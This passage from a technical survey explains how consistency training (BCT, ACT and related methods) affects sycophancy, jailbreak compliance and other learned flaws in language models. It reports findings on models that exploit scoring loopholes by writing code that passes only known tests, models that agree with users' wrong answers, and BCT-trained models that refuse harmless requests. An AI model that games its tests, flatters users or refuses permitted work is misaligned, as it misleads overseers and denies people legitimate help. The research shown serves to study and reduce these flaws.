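$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The average covers every layer, but only the run of tokens at the end that the two prompts share. Attempts to match all positions had led to erratic behaviour. InfoAC's consistency penalty instead pulled the vectors for different orders towards their average.

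Irpan and colleagues used each method to train four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025, then tested the models on MMLU questions. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of questions on which the model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and the second is its accuracy without a suggestion.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
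| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 64.0% / 58.6% | 61.7% / 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 82.4% / 77.7% | 80.0% / 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 73.3% / 66.5% | 74.0% / 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 79.5% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models, with gains of 10 to 15 points in avoiding the suggestion and little change in accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve, and gained 3.2 points with BCT and only 0.7 with ACT. Its accuracy fell slightly with both.

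The effect of response training also depends on the teacher model. Irpan and colleagues repeated the training with targets written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and much weaker model than Gemini. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it avoided the suggested answer 81.4% of the time, less often than before training. The same targets did less damage to the Gemma models, whose accuracy changed by between −8.2 and +0.4 percentage points.

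### Harmful requests and needless refusals

The same approach applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that add text around a harmful request to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. Irpan and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the altered one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two test sets contain harmful requests, so lower is better. The last two contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so higher is better.

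| Training | Complied, ClearHarm | Complied, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly eliminated harmful compliance on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The harmless sets are small (86 and 105 items), but a 25-point drop is well outside the margin of error. Ordinary users would see fewer needless refusals than in this test, since most of their requests do not look harmful.

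The trade-off was milder on the Gemma models. Averaged over the two harmful sets, BCT reduced compliance from 47–70% to 9–27%, and the share of harmless requests the models answered fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. ACT reduced compliance only to 19–58% but barely changed the share of harmless requests answered.

The needless refusals probably come from how the training examples were selected. Every clean response that passed the filter was a refusal, so BCT never trained the model to answer anything. Although each of those refusals was correct, the model learned to refuse too broadly. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would address this, but they did not test it.

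### Which part of the network to match

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new methods. One matches the attention weights using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the other matches the states inside the feed-forward networks using cosine similarity. They trained five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on 4,000 prompts containing biasing cues.

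The table shows how much of the original bias remained, averaged over the five models.

| What training matches | Unseen cues | Suggested answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Responses (BCT) | 78% | 95% |
| Vectors after each layer (ACT) | 4% | 3% |
| Feed-forward states | 19% | 10% |
| Attention weights | 2% | 9% |

All three methods that match internal states generalised well to unseen cues, and accuracy on clean MMLU questions changed by less than 2 points. BCT had no effect on the MMLU bias of Gemma 3 4B, but Irpan and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate separately for each method, found that it worked as well as ACT on the same model. Gautam and colleagues may therefore have trained BCT too weakly.

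None of the methods reliably eliminated sycophancy on a broader test, in which users describe themselves and the model tends to agree with their presumed views. The original models agreed 90% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. After training, the average was between 78% and 84%, depending on the method. BCT had the lowest average, mainly because Gemma 3 27B fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models hardly improved with BCT.

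The three internal methods seem to correct the model in similar ways. Training with one also lowered the losses of the other two, and the average changes they made to the model's vectors pointed in similar directions. BCT changed the vectors in a different direction. In a summary of the work, Gautam and colleagues recommend matching internal states when added text causes the problem and the remaining tokens have counterparts in the clean prompt, and matching responses when the problem develops over a whole response or conversation.

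Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on order, used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers. The model was then tested with misleading background facts placed either before or after a question, and a judge model scored how well its responses fitted human values, from 0 to 100. The consistency training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came first, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came last. The test covered only five sets of facts, but the scores fell on all five when the facts came last.

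The paper's clearest example of harmful transfer is less reliable. Gautam and colleagues write that the same calmness training raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%, but elsewhere they give 87% as the share of harmful requests that the trained model refused.

### What happens when the teacher is flawed

Irpan and colleagues warned that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe if its clean responses were bad, and filtered their data to avoid this. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied that case deliberately. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to create 108 flawed versions, each with one of four flaws:

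- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model judges a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

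They then applied seven consistency methods. Two were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the flawed model generated its own training responses, and the methods differed in how they processed them:

- keep the response to which the model gives the highest average probability
- let a separate ranking model choose among responses generated in different ways
- keep an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format
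- have the model revise its draft
- have the model score its response and add the score to the text

The table shows the average change in each flaw, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. "Self-training" is a control in which the model trains on a single response to each prompt, with no selection or revision.

| Flaw | Rate before | ACT | BCT | Other five methods | Self-training |
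|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 | +4.2 | −0.7 |

Across all seven methods, emergent misalignment shrank in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Spurious correlation shrank in half of them, as chance would predict. Sycophancy shrank in only 25%, though runs with no change count here as runs where the flaw did not shrink.

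The large effects of ACT and BCT call for caution because the training seems to have badly damaged the models. The ACT and BCT models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU after training, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. On GPQA, another multiple-choice test, the BCT models averaged 1.5%, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. A model in that state may stop exploiting loopholes only because it can no longer do the task, so the smaller effects of the other five methods are better evidence.

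### Why some flaws grew

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviour, which varies from one response to the next, and strengthens stable behaviour. They compared how a small and a large Llama model responded to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts at reward hacking took many forms.

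Africa and Mani's results with 70-billion-parameter models complicate this. Emergent misalignment shrank in all ten runs, but reward hacking shrank in none and rose by 23 points on average. They suggest that larger models exploit loopholes more coherently, so their reward hacking is no longer brittle. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they ran each combination of model and method only once.

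They also derived a condition for methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ shows the flaw, and let $S_{\max}$ be the highest of $k$ scores. The probability that the chosen response shows the flaw is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{\max})\big]$$

Choosing from more candidates makes a flaw more common in the training data if flawed responses tend to score higher, and rarer if they tend to score lower. The flaw rate usually differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring responses, and choosing from more candidates did not reliably help. In one test on reward hacking, a method that reduced the flaw by 22 points with a single candidate had no effect with eight.

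Selection therefore explains little of the decrease in reward hacking, and self-training achieved much of it without selection. Africa and Mani attribute the decrease mainly to training on the model's own responses. They attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection and revision, since self-training left it almost unchanged. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because only one of the five methods increased sycophancy significantly more than self-training did.

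Most of the increase also came from one model. With the five methods that generate training responses, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. The 4.2-point average weights five models about equally, so the other three must have risen by less than half a point on average.

These results seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with models whose clean responses were usually sound, whereas the models they used themselves often showed the flaw even on clean prompts. This explanation does not fully fit their example, in which the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no user answer to agree with. The damage to the models' abilities could partly explain the different results, because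 a model has to solve the problem before it can correct the user.

Using a stronger model to write training responses did not always help. In a test on reward hacking, Africa and Mani replaced half the training responses with ones from another model. Responses from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5 to 39.0 points, but those from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model shrank it from 24.9 to 2.4 points. Africa and Mani suggest that the stronger model's responses may have differed too much from what the smaller model would write.

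### Choosing a teacher among orders

One-way matching copies the teacher's wrong answers as well as its right ones. In the first section's table of invented answers, the model gets two of the four questions right under each of the four orders. If a developer chose any one order as the teacher and the other three came to match it perfectly, average accuracy would stay at 50%. Worst-order accuracy would rise from 25% to 50%, but so would the consistently-wrong rate.

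Average accuracy rises only if the model is more accurate on the teacher version of the prompt than on the versions trained to match it. Clean prompts usually meet this condition. Gemma 3 27B answered 81.4% of clean MMLU questions correctly. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 32.2% of the time, so its accuracy was at most 67.8%.

A list has no clean order, since its items have to appear in some sequence. The trusted version can instead be a list ordered by a good search ranking, or a prompt that shows the model one item at a time. In Gruber's tests, Perplexity's older decision model ranked passages much better when it scored them one at a time than when it saw them in a shuffled list. Its one-at-a-time scores might make good training targets for the shuffled version, though Gruber did not train a model this way.

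The distinction between brittle and stable flaws may also apply to order, though Africa and Mani did not test reordering. A penalty could remove a brittle error, which would appear in only a few orders, but it could spread a stable error from most orders to the rest, as happens when a wrong majority answer serves as the teacher.

The filter that Irpan and colleagues used would be harder to apply to order sensitivity. They could check whether a model had refused a harmful request without needing an answer key. To keep only the questions that the model answers correctly in the teacher order, developers need the correct answers, and they could then train on those answers directly.
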